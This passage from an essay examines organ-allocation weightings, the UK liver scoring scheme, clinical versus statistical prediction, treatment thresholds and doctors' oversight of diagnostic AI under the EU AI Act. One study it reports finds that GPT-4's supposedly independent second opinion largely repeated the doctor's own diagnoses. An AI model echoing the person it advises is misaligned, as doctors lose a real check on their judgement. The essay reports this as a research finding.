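| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.62 | A |

Better data could change the candidates' scores. If a blood test lowered A's urgency to 0.7, for example, A would need a weight above two-thirds to win. But no blood test can show whether the weight should be 0.4 or 0.6.

The weight also has no meaning until somebody chooses the scales. Suppose the benefit scores of 0.4 and 0.8 stand for four and eight extra years of life, out of a maximum of ten. If the hospital used a maximum of twenty years instead, the same patients would score 0.2 and 0.4, and the tipping point would fall from 0.5 to one-third. A committee that kept its weight at 0.4 would then give the organ to A instead of B, without changing its mind about either patient.

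The formula cannot represent incommensurate claims. At a weight of 0.5, raising A's benefit score from 0.40 to 0.41 would put A ahead by 0.005, and A would get the organ. That would be right if the two claims had been exactly equal, but such a small improvement should not decide between incommensurate claims.

Many comparisons do not depend on the exact weight. A third candidate, C, with 0.8 on urgency and 0.7 on benefit, would outscore both A and B at every weight between 0.25 and 0.75.

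### The Transplant Benefit Score

British health officials faced a similar choice over how to allocate donor livers. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the old system, in which livers were offered to transplant centres by region and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need. In 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme introduced a national list and, for most patients on it, a Transplant Benefit Score.

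The charity British Liver Trust explains that the National Health Service (NHS) considered three goals: treating the sickest patients first (need), treating those who would live longest after a transplant (utility), and treating those whose lives a transplant would extend the most (benefit). It could not weight all three equally, because "they would each pick a different person". The NHS chose benefit. For each liver, a score compares each patient's chance of being alive in five years with and without the transplant, and the patient with the largest difference gets the offer. Somebody had to choose the score's goal even though it is a conventional statistical formula that does not use modern machine learning.

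After the change, fewer people died on the waiting list in the short term, and death rates became more equal across age groups. But livers also went to older patients instead of younger ones. According to TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*, the BBC reported NHS figures showing that younger people waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill" they were, as quoted by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, a post in the newsletter AI Snake Oil.

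The five-year horizon can produce such results. In an invented example, a 30-year-old has a 55% chance of being alive in five years without a transplant and a 95% chance with one, a difference of 40 percentage points. A 65-year-old's chances are 15% and 80%, a difference of 65 points, so the older patient gets the liver. But the younger patient might live another 35 years with it, and the score does not count survival beyond five years. A longer horizon could reverse the ranking even if every five-year prediction stayed the same.

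According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, one of the scheme's official aims was to gain more years of life from the available livers. Ignoring survival beyond five years serves that aim badly. But predicting survival over thirty years is much harder, and many people would deny that the young have a stronger claim just because they have more years ahead of them.

A score that depends heavily on the risk of dying soon can also be a poor guide for patients with cancer. Someone with a liver tumour whose liver still works fairly well may have a low risk of dying in the next few months, but the tumour can grow until a transplant is no longer possible. The scheme used separate statistical models for patients with and without cancer, and critics also questioned the score's predictions. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) stressed the importance of transparency in *Implausible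 algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in The Lancet.

The first changes to the score were small. According to a monitoring report by NHS Blood and Transplant, officials updated the score's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, they set the factor for whether a patient was in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer.

A full review then proposed much larger changes. PSC Support's *NLOS* describes the draft recommendations of September 2025. (PSC is a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood, so the score's treatment of age matters a great deal to the charity.) The draft proposed a need-based score that would include quality of life and stop using age as an unadjusted variable. It would bring cancer and less common conditions into a single system, with extra points for certain diagnoses. Patients could appeal, and a public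 tool would let people calculate scores. The charity was concerned that the NHS had agreed to some earlier adjustments but had not made them for more than five years. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who had co-written the Lancet article, would help lead its implementation.

Some of these changes correct mistakes, but moving from benefit to need changes the scheme's purpose, and better predictions could not have shown which purpose was right. Some patients who would have received a liver under the old score will not receive one under the new score.

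### When treatment is futile

Doctors face a similar problem when they consider stopping treatment because it is futile. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that "futile" has several meanings. It can mean that treatment has too little chance of working, or that the life it would preserve is too poor. For example, surgery may successfully treat a blocked bowel in a permanently unconscious patient who will never be aware of the benefit. Doctors also sometimes tell families that treatment is futile when the real reason for stopping is its cost.

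Suppose software accurately predicts that a patient in intensive care has a 2% chance of leaving hospital alive. A doctor who calls treatment futile below 1% will continue, while one who sets the threshold at 5% will stop. Prince and colleagues think machine learning could improve the estimate but could not determine where to set the threshold. They note that any such threshold is arbitrary, and that a patient may reasonably want even a very small chance if the alternative is certain death.

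They suggest that software could show the result under several standards and let people with the authority choose among them. For this patient, it might show that treatment passes a 1% threshold but fails the hospital's cost-effectiveness test. That would at least prevent a doctor from presenting a decision about money as a medical fact.

They also suggest, less convincingly, that a hospital could rank patients by cost and by likelihood of success, then multiply the two ranks to get a single number. But ranking discards the size of the differences. A patient whose treatment costs £10 more than the next patient's would drop just as far as one whose treatment costs £100,000 more.

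Disputes about futility also involve unknown facts, and doctors' own decisions can make those facts harder to learn. If doctors stop treating everyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 5%, almost all of those patients will die, and the records will seem to confirm that treatment would have been futile. Prince and colleagues propose giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced.

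When people cannot agree on a definition, they often settle for a procedure. In Texas, a doctor who has consulted an ethics committee may withdraw treatment. In Canada, an independent board or the person who decides for the patient, not the doctor, has the final say on withdrawing potentially life-sustaining treatment. Critics of ethics committees complain that the committees merely pass the decision from one group of doctors to another, without giving the second group any criteria for making it.

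### Ways of settling the weights

The simplest way to specify the reasons is to choose one precise weighting, such as 0.55 on urgency, and apply it to everyone. Similar patients then get similar treatment, and a surgeon cannot adjust the weight to help a friend. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, object to relying on values that designers have fixed in advance. They argue that people partly work out what a value like fairness means by interpreting it in particular cases. Fixing it in the software leaves ethical choices to technical experts, and doctors may find those choices hard to overturn. The ranking can also seem more precise than it is, because a doctor who sees only the ranking may not realise that a weight of 0.45 would have been just as reasonable.

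The person deciding could instead commit to one option, as Chang suggests. This suits patients choosing their own treatment but is much less suitable for sharing out organs. If one surgeon committed to helping the sickest and another to helping the youngest, a patient's chances would depend on who was on duty.

Discretion can still help people whom a rule treats badly. About half of Britain's donor livers go through the national scheme. The others come from donors who died after their hearts stopped, and doctors at the nearest transplant centre choose who gets them. PSC Support called this a "lifeline" for some of its patients and wanted to keep it until a revised national system had proved fair.

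Software could also flag open cases instead of ranking them, an idea Kozlovski credits to Goodman. A hospital might regard every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as defensible, and have the program flag two candidates only if their order changes within that range. It would flag A and B, but would still put C ahead of both. Kozlovski objects that such a program would be of little use if most cases were open. A donor liver does not keep for long, so a doctor would have to choose quickly, perhaps relying on the prejudices the program was supposed to keep out. She could draw lots, which would at least give both patients a chance. The range also depends on a judgement about values. If the hospital thought only weights from 0.55 to 0.65 were defensible, A would rank above B at every weight in the range, and the program would not flag the case.

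Anyone might need an organ one day, which is a good reason to involve the public in choosing the weights. Gundersen and Bærøe want public deliberation when a technology fundamentally changes the conditions under which doctors and patients decide together. In most other cases, they prefer collaboration between doctors, designers and ethicists. They do not work out how to organise the deliberation, although this matters a lot. In the liver review, patients, families and professionals shared their views over a year. But PSC Support's notice of the final stage listed just two webinars for presenting the draft recommendations and taking comments. Both were on the same day, and the one for charities lasted an hour.

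Even a well-organised deliberation may neglect minorities. Prince and colleagues suggest that hospitals could survey local people about when treatment is worthwhile, and use the results to judge whether a patient's request is reasonable. But a survey measures how common a view is, and an uncommon view can still be reasonable. People with a rare disease would also have little influence on a vote about how to allocate donor livers.

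A hospital could also put the weights in the kind of revisable agenda that Baum, Kiener and colleagues propose. They accept that careful people acting in good faith will specify the reasons differently, and that each may be unsure of their own view. An agenda should therefore be open to challenge and show which parts are provisional, and people could test a draft on simulated cases before using it. For the organ program, the hospital could publish its weight, show how many rankings would change if the weight were 0.4 or 0.6, and reconsider it every year. This seems the best approach for scarce organs, because it gives doctors a definite rule to apply today without claiming that the rule is the only reasonable one. Public deliberation and appeals can both inform the revisions.

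Revision comes too late for patients who lost out under the old rule, and the liver scheme shows how slow it can be. Public pressure may also influence which rules get revised. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), NHS Blood and Transplant announced in December 2026 that it would give children much higher priority for adult donor hearts. Until then, children had been behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and doctors and families had complained that children waited five times longer. The change may well be right, but sick children attract more public sympathy than, for example, middle-aged people whose livers have failed because of alcohol. A fair review would have to look for patients who have nobody campaigning for them.

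Whichever method a hospital uses, it must also rely on predictions of how long each patient will live. The British Liver Trust describes these as a "best guess" that is based on what happened to similar patients in the past and does not account for differences between people.

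## What an accurate prediction does and does not settle

The British Liver Trust's caveat, that predictions based on similar patients miss the differences between people, is an old one. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to the inference that a young offender from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending because 80% of such offenders do. Allport thought this offender was certain either to reoffend or not to, depending on the causes in his own life. Ten years later, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered doctors who made the same objection. If every patient is unique, Hill wrote, then past patients cannot guide the doctor any more than they can guide the statistician. Hill seems right, since a doctor who expects a clot is also relying on patients she has seen before.

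In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing how well clinicians and simple formulas use past cases to make predictions. The formulas were seldom worse and often much better. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces the evidence back to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

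Later reviews support Meehl. Grove and colleagues (2000) compared formulas with clinicians on 136 predictions. Formulas were better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were roughly level in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found a similar pattern. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout turned such findings into a "Golden Rule" that, given the same evidence, statistical rules predict at least as reliably as human experts, and typically more so. One of their examples is a formula that predicted the auction prices of mature Bordeaux better than expert wine tasters did.

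It is tempting to conclude that people should simply do what the more accurate system implies:

1. The system predicts better than the person.
2. Better predictions lead to better decisions.
3. People ought to decide as well as they can.
4. So the system's prediction should prevail over the person's judgement.

Bjerring and Busch reach a more cautious version of this conclusion in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. They argue that if AI comes to surpass practitioners, practitioners will have a prima facie duty to align their medical verdicts with it, though other considerations could outweigh that duty.

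### Why formulas win on average

Meehl's comparison covered only questions with a short list of possible answers. The clinician and the formula had to use the same data, and Meehl judged both by their average success. Recht shows that these conditions almost guarantee the result.

Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and 20 of them go on to have a clot. A common way to mark predictions is the Brier score, which takes the gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for a clot, 0 for none), squares it, and averages the results. Lower scores are better. Someone who predicts the same probability *p* for all 100 patients scores

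0.2(1 − *p*)² + 0.8*p*²

The score is lowest, at 0.16, when *p* is 0.2, the actual rate. A doctor might instead try to name the twenty patients who will have a clot. If she has only the patients' identical records to go on, she will on average pick four correctly, miss sixteen and raise sixteen false alarms, for a score of 0.32.

Recht proves that, for any scoring rule that averages over people, the best prediction for a patient depends only on the rule and on how often the outcome occurs among patients with the same data. Counting past cases is an obvious way to estimate that rate, so Recht calls the game "rigged" in favour of statistics.

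But the proof is about the best possible rule, and a hospital has to use the program it bought. That program may have learned from only three patients with this man's combination of illnesses, or from patients treated ten years ago. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. A hospital therefore has to check Premise 1 for each program among its own patients, and recheck it over time.

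### From a prediction to a decision

Even if Premise 1 is true, a probability does not tell anyone what to do. Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of having a disease, and no further test is available. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who is ill, and *H* the harm of treating someone who is well. The expected benefit of treatment is *pB* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*, so treatment is worthwhile if

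*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Adding *pH* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *H*, and therefore

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Pauker and Kassirer introduced this treatment threshold in 1975. Suppose *p* is 0.20 and *B* is 10:

| | *H* = 1 | *H* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Expected benefit | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected harm | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Right decision | Treat | Do not treat |

So the same accurate prediction supports opposite decisions for the two patients, and both decisions are right. The harm might be greater for the second patient because his kidneys are failing, which another test could reveal. Or he might have the same side effects as the first patient but mind them more, in which case no test would help.

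A better prediction changes the decision only if it moves the probability across a patient's threshold. If an improved program put the probability at 25%, the first patient should still have the treatment and the second still should not. At 35%, both should have it.

The formula does not fit every case. The pneumonia patient has no clot yet, and the anticoagulant is supposed to prevent one. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that when the "disease" is the very event that treatment should prevent, the old formula counts that event twice, once in the probability and once in the benefit. They propose a different threshold for the patient's risk without treatment:

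threshold = (badness of a bleed relative to a clot × added risk of a bleed) / proportion of clots prevented

For the pneumonia patient, the threshold is 2 × 0.04 / 0.5, or 16%, if he thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a clot, and 24% if he thinks it is three times as bad. His risk of 20% lies between the two, so the choice depends on how much worse he thinks a bleed is.

Djulbegovic and colleagues applied their formula to a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in people who had already had a clot. Another clot followed in 7.1% of those on a placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug, a reduction of 81%. The researchers put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%. For someone who thinks clots and bleeds are equally bad, the drug is therefore worth taking if the risk of another clot is above 5.9%. The old formula would have put this threshold at an absurd 83%. Earlier research had found that most patients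 thought a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would have accepted 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and for them the threshold is 0.3%. So if a patient's risk of another clot is 5%, taking the drug fits most patients' values, but not those of someone who thinks clots and bleeds are equally bad.

These calculations also need to include the effect of treatment, which a risk score may not show. In one well-known case, a neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The ranking was accurate because hospitals typically sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the score to decide who could do without intensive care would have withheld it from patients who were surviving because of it. The network accurately predicted patients'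 risk under the usual treatment, but the hospital needed to know their risk without intensive care.

### From the average to one patient

Some questions involve no weighing of harms, such as whether a scan shows a clot. Suppose a system answers this question correctly for 90% of patients and a clinician does so for 80%, and suppose their errors are independent. Among 100 patients, we would expect:

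| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 72 | 18 |
| System wrong | 8 | 2 |

The clinician and the system disagree about 26 of every 100 patients, and the system is right about 18 of those 26 (69%). If the clinician knows only the two track records, she should go with the system whenever they disagree. But in those cases she should be only 69% confident in it, rather than 90%, and for the other 8 patients she will give up a correct answer for a wrong one.

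The clinician's and the system's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a blurred scan is hard for both. The more errors they share, the more often the system is right when they disagree. At one extreme, the clinician is wrong whenever the system is, so they disagree about only ten patients and the system is right about all ten. At the other extreme, they never make the same mistake, so they disagree about 30 patients and the system is right about 20. With these track records, the system is right in at least two-thirds of disagreements.

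This assumes that the clinician has no information that the system lacks. Meehl gave the example of Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg, which the table of past Fridays does not take into account. Anyone who knows about the leg should estimate his chance of going as close to zero. This does not violate Bishop and Trout's rule, because the person is using evidence that the table lacks.

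Suppose that in 6 of the 26 disagreements the clinician has seen something relevant that the system lacks, and that she is right in 5 of those 6. In the other 20 she is right only 3 times. If she follows her own judgment in the 6 cases and the system in the 20, she will be right about 94 patients in 100 (the 72 on whom both were right, plus 5, plus 17), compared with 90 for the system alone.

People can also claim broken-leg exceptions too often. If the clinician claimed special knowledge in 16 of the 26 disagreements and was right in only 6 of them, the same policy would give 86 correct answers (72, plus 6, plus 8), and she would do better to follow the system every time. Meehl therefore wanted to record how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different. If they still do worse than the table, we should ignore them, and "always the actuary will have the final word".

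That policy is sensible when a doctor just feels surer than usual, but less convincing when there is an actual broken leg. We don't need to count cases to know that professors with broken legs rarely go to the cinema, and some exceptions are so rare that no hospital will ever have enough cases to count. In such cases, it matters whether the doctor can point to a fact that others can check and explain why it makes a difference. "He has been walking the corridors all day" passes this test, but "I have a bad feeling about him" does not. Some bad feelings are accurate, and Meehl's record is the right tool for assessing them.

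Recht also worries that practitioners who constantly defer to software will lose their expertise. If so, a hospital that always followed the system might slowly lose its ability to notice the exceptions.

Average accuracy can also hide a much higher error rate in a minority of patients. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients have a rare blood disorder. The system's predictions are correct for 874 of the other 950 patients (92%) but for only 26 of the 50 with the disorder (52%). Its overall accuracy is still 90%. If the clinician is correct for 80% of patients in each group, she is much more reliable than the system for patients with the disorder. If their errors are again independent, the system would be right in only about 21% of their disagreements about these patients.

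The remedy is to report accuracy for each group separately, but a group of fifty patients is too small to give a precise figure, and each patient belongs to many groups. A 70-year-old man with a blood disorder and failing kidneys might be the only such patient the hospital has seen this year.

Overall accuracy counts all errors equally. If 10% of scans show a clot, a program that always reported "no clot" would be right 90% of the time but miss every clot.

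### Accurate about the wrong thing

People measure accuracy against what they have recorded, which may differ from what they care about. For example, many blood clots go undetected unless a doctor orders a scan. If one ward scans every patient and another scans hardly any, the records will show more clots on the first ward even if clots are equally common on both. A program could predict these records perfectly and still be wrong about which patients on the second ward have clots, and an audit against the same records would not reveal the error.

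A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for the one people care about. The best-known example of a bad proxy in medicine comes from the cost-based algorithm examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019). American health systems used the algorithm to select patients with complex needs for programmes that offered more nursing attention and extra appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were put forward automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th.

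The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because the algorithm predicted costs, and poorer access to care had kept Black patients' costs down. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

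More accurate predictions of cost would not have solved this, because the costs really were lower. The designers had to choose a different target, such as the number of chronic illnesses a patient has. That would also have been a proxy, because the programmes were meant for the people who would benefit most. Health systems assumed these were the people with the greatest needs, but an extra appointment may not help some very sick patients, while a phone call from a nurse might keep a moderately sick patient out of hospital.

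Researchers can study how closely patients' costs track how ill they are, or how closely illness tracks how much they would benefit, but the findings cannot settle whether a programme should help the sickest patients or those who would benefit most. British officials faced the same choice when deciding how to allocate donor livers.

### Accuracy or an explanation

Many of the most accurate systems are opaque even to their designers, so a hospital may have to choose between the most accurate system and one its doctors can understand. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

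Those who put accuracy first point out that doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done a lot of harm. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not. Doctors also cannot fully explain their own hunches. On this view, people should test each system carefully for one task and use it only for that task. A hospital that chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to understand will miss diagnoses that it could have made.

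The comparison with lithium is helpful but incomplete. A doctor who does not know how lithium works can still look up which patients took part in the trials and whether hers resembles them. If an opaque program recommends a treatment that nobody has tested for her patient's illness, she has no trials to look up. For a program that only makes predictions, the hospital can provide much of the missing information by publishing which patients it tested the program on and how accurate the predictions were.

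Defenders of interpretable systems reply that patients benefit only from what doctors do with a prediction. Experts often reject software they cannot understand, especially after they have seen it make a mistake. Suppose doctors alone are right 80% of the time and an opaque system is right 92% of the time. If doctors accept the system's answer in only half of cases, regardless of whether it is correct, they will be right 86% of the time. A simpler system that is right 89% of the time would lead to better decisions if doctors accepted its answer in 90% of cases, because they would then be right about 88% of the time.

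These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the doctors' habits. If they learned to accept the opaque system's answer just as often, they would be right 91% of the time. So the argument is mainly a reason to test how doctors perform with a system, as in trials that compare people, systems, and the two together. It gives a hospital no reason to prefer the simpler system if doctors use both systems equally well.

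The choice between an accurate model and an understandable one may also arise less often than people assume. Some computer scientists argue that on structured data, such as ages and blood test results, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. They add that understanding a model makes it easier to find and fix problems in the data. If they are right, the simple model is the better choice in those cases.

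The asthma case shows both the value and the danger of a readable model. Staff who could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death would probably have asked why, and found out that patients with asthma were receiving intensive care. But someone might also have concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia, because a readable model shows a correlation without showing its cause.

The value of an explanation depends partly on how soon people learn whether a prediction was right. If a second test checks a program's reading of a scan the next day, a hospital can rely on the program's track record. When a program predicts survival over ten years, however, the first patients' results will arrive long after doctors have changed their treatments, so doctors have more need to know what the prediction depends on.

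### Which questions accuracy can settle

A single output such as "give the anticoagulant" answers several questions at once, and each needs a different kind of evidence:

| Question about the pneumonia patient | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does this scan show a clot? | The more accurate reader, unless the other has extra information |
| How likely is a clot if nobody treats him? | The more accurate prediction, tested on untreated patients like him |
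| How far would the drug reduce that risk? | A trial, or other evidence of what the drug causes |
| Is something important missing from his record? | Asking him, examining him or calling the other hospital |
| How bad is a bleed compared with a clot? | His own view, once he understands what each would mean |

Accuracy is the right test for the first two questions. Each has an answer that does not depend on anyone's values, and similar cases come up often enough to measure who gets it right. On these questions, a doctor who prefers her own estimate needs a reason like the broken leg. Seniority is not such a reason, and neither is the fact that every patient is unique.

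Premise 3, that people ought to decide as well as they can, therefore supports using the best available estimate. It does not support deciding by the estimate alone, because deciding well also depends on the other answers in the table. A doctor can accept the program's 20% estimate and still advise against the drug because of how strongly her patient wants to avoid a bleed. A duty to align one's verdicts with an accurate system, like the one Bjerring and Busch describe, is most plausible for verdicts about facts, although when a clinician must defer is a further question.

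## Whether the power to overrule a system amounts to control

A doctor who knows something the clot program lacks can act on it only if she can set the program's advice aside. European law is due to guarantee her that power. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. It lists five things that the people who do the overseeing must be able to do:

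| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What it serves |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions | Tracing, which needs someone who understands the system, and tracking, if they act on what they see |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny | Tracking, since a doctor who accepts everything cannot respond to what the program misses |
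| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Both, since a doctor who misreads "high risk" neither understands the system nor responds to the real risk |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Tracking |
| (e) | Stop the system safely | Tracking, when the software is failing for everyone |

In clause (d), "override" means that a person overrules the system.

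Tracing also requires the overseer to understand that others may hold her responsible for what the system does, but none of the clauses requires this. The omission fits the article's stated aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That aim is closer to the view of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, who are concerned with unacceptable risks, than to the view of writers who want control in order to preserve responsibility.

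The rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most clinical decision support falls under the later date, because software that needs outside certification as a medical device counts as high-risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. That date is also uncertain, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. The European Parliament is due to vote on simplifying the device rules this December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

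All five clauses concern what people are able to do. A vendor could largely satisfy clause (d) by adding a "cancel" button, but it would take experiments to find out whether doctors would press it at the right moment.

### Forty-eight people and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with heart sounds. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

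In fact the researchers had edited the advice. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of the heart sound on the screen also came from a different recording, another clue that something had broken.

Half the participants saw the advice before they listened. The others had to listen and commit to an answer first, and could revise it after seeing the advice. Psychologists call this technique cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to help people catch the AI's mistakes.

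Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The group that decided before seeing the advice did no better overall than the group that saw the advice first, and it did worse in the last block (52% correct against 65%). Its members' initial answers had not become significantly less accurate, so the loss came from changes they made after seeing the advice. The advice in that block was always wrong, so everyone who changed an answer to agree with it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

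Few people noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Six of the 48 mentioned it afterwards, and only 18 did so even when the researchers asked about changes in the system. In the group that decided first, people's confidence in their own initial answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led them to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

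That reasoning was sensible, since someone who knows only that a system has the better track record should usually side with it. The participants' mistake was to keep believing the figure, but they were not told which of their answers were correct. Doctors often don't find out either, since a patient whose heart murmur they missed may not come back for years.

The experiment had only 24 people in each group, and they had no patient to examine. The AI deteriorated much faster than most real systems would. It also always deteriorated in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change. Nobody can tell how much of the result in the last block came from the wrong advice and how much from the mismatched pictures. The two groups did about equally well over the whole experiment, so it would be rash to conclude that deciding first is harmful.

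Still, the participants had all the power that clause (d) describes. They could choose either answer and replay each recording as often as they liked, with no manager to object and no patient waiting. In this case, the power to overrule the system did not give people enough control to catch a system that was always wrong.

### Doctors, software and both together

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The doctor and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the doctor alone. In all four blocks, the pair did worse than its better member, which was the AI in the first block and the unaided human in the other three.

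This is a common result. Grove and colleagues' review mostly compared clinicians with formulas, whereas Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) studied people and AI working together. Their meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). On average, the pairs did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Compared with the better of the two, pairs gained 0.46 where people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. This may be because people who are good at a task are also good at recognising bad advice about it.

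The heart-sound experiment is an exception to that last pattern. People were better than the AI in the later blocks but still did worse when they worked with it, probably because they did not know they were better. Skill at a task may protect people only if they also have a realistic idea of how good the system is.

Trials with language models have had mixed results. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some of the same researchers then tried to close the gap. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself and then list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor and why. The 70 doctors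 scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different.

Changing how doctors and the AI worked together therefore seems to have made a large difference, but nothing in the results suggests that the doctors improved on the AI. The AI's analysis was meant to be an independent second opinion, but when the doctor answered first, it contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI seems to have been influenced by what the doctor had written, so a doctor who took its agreement as confirmation would have been relying partly on their own opinion repeated back to them.

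Two smaller studies also found that AI helped. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors gave a correct diagnosis in 65% of simulated consultations without AI and 75% with it. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports that nine primary care doctors followed 50.5% of the relevant guidelines unaided and 70.0% after reading an AI's recommendations. These doctors often picked out the advice they thought useful instead of simply copying it. The same paper cites earlier work in which clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI, strengths that a score for guideline adherence would not measure.

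Higher scores do not show that doctors are in control. A doctor who copied every answer from a system that is right 92% of the time would score 92% without exercising any control. To find out whether doctors are overseeing a system, we have to look separately at the cases it gets wrong.

### Errors in both directions

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced radiologists, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

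A system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. An eye-tracking study, also in Sánchez's review, tested ten British breast-screening readers. Their median sensitivity to cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If the clot program shows no warning, a doctor may look less carefully for a clot than she would have without the program.

Other studies found more resistance to bad advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors' accuracy held steady even when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, though medical students deferred to it more. A radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, found that AI feedback had a modest effect, raising participants' accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowering it by 4.8 points when the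 AI was wrong. If those two effects stayed the same however often the AI was right, the feedback would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than 26% of the time (4.8 divided by 18.2). For the students in the study, who gained 13.0 points when the AI was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, the threshold would be 42%. So an AI can improve average results while making its users worse at catching its errors.

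Doctors also reject correct advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed valve. Unaided, they misdiagnosed severe narrowing 20.6% of the time. The AI identified every severe case, but its help reduced their misdiagnosis rate only slightly. Most of their errors involved a less typical form of the disease, and these errors persisted even though the AI had given the correct diagnosis.

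Cardiologists in a study by Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) said they disagreed with an AI mainly because it could not take account of the patient's history and other illnesses. That is a good reason when the history changes the diagnosis. But people can give the same reason for ignoring a system that is right, and a hospital cannot tell whether the doctor or the system was right without checking what the patients turned out to have.

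### Whether doctors lose the skill to disagree

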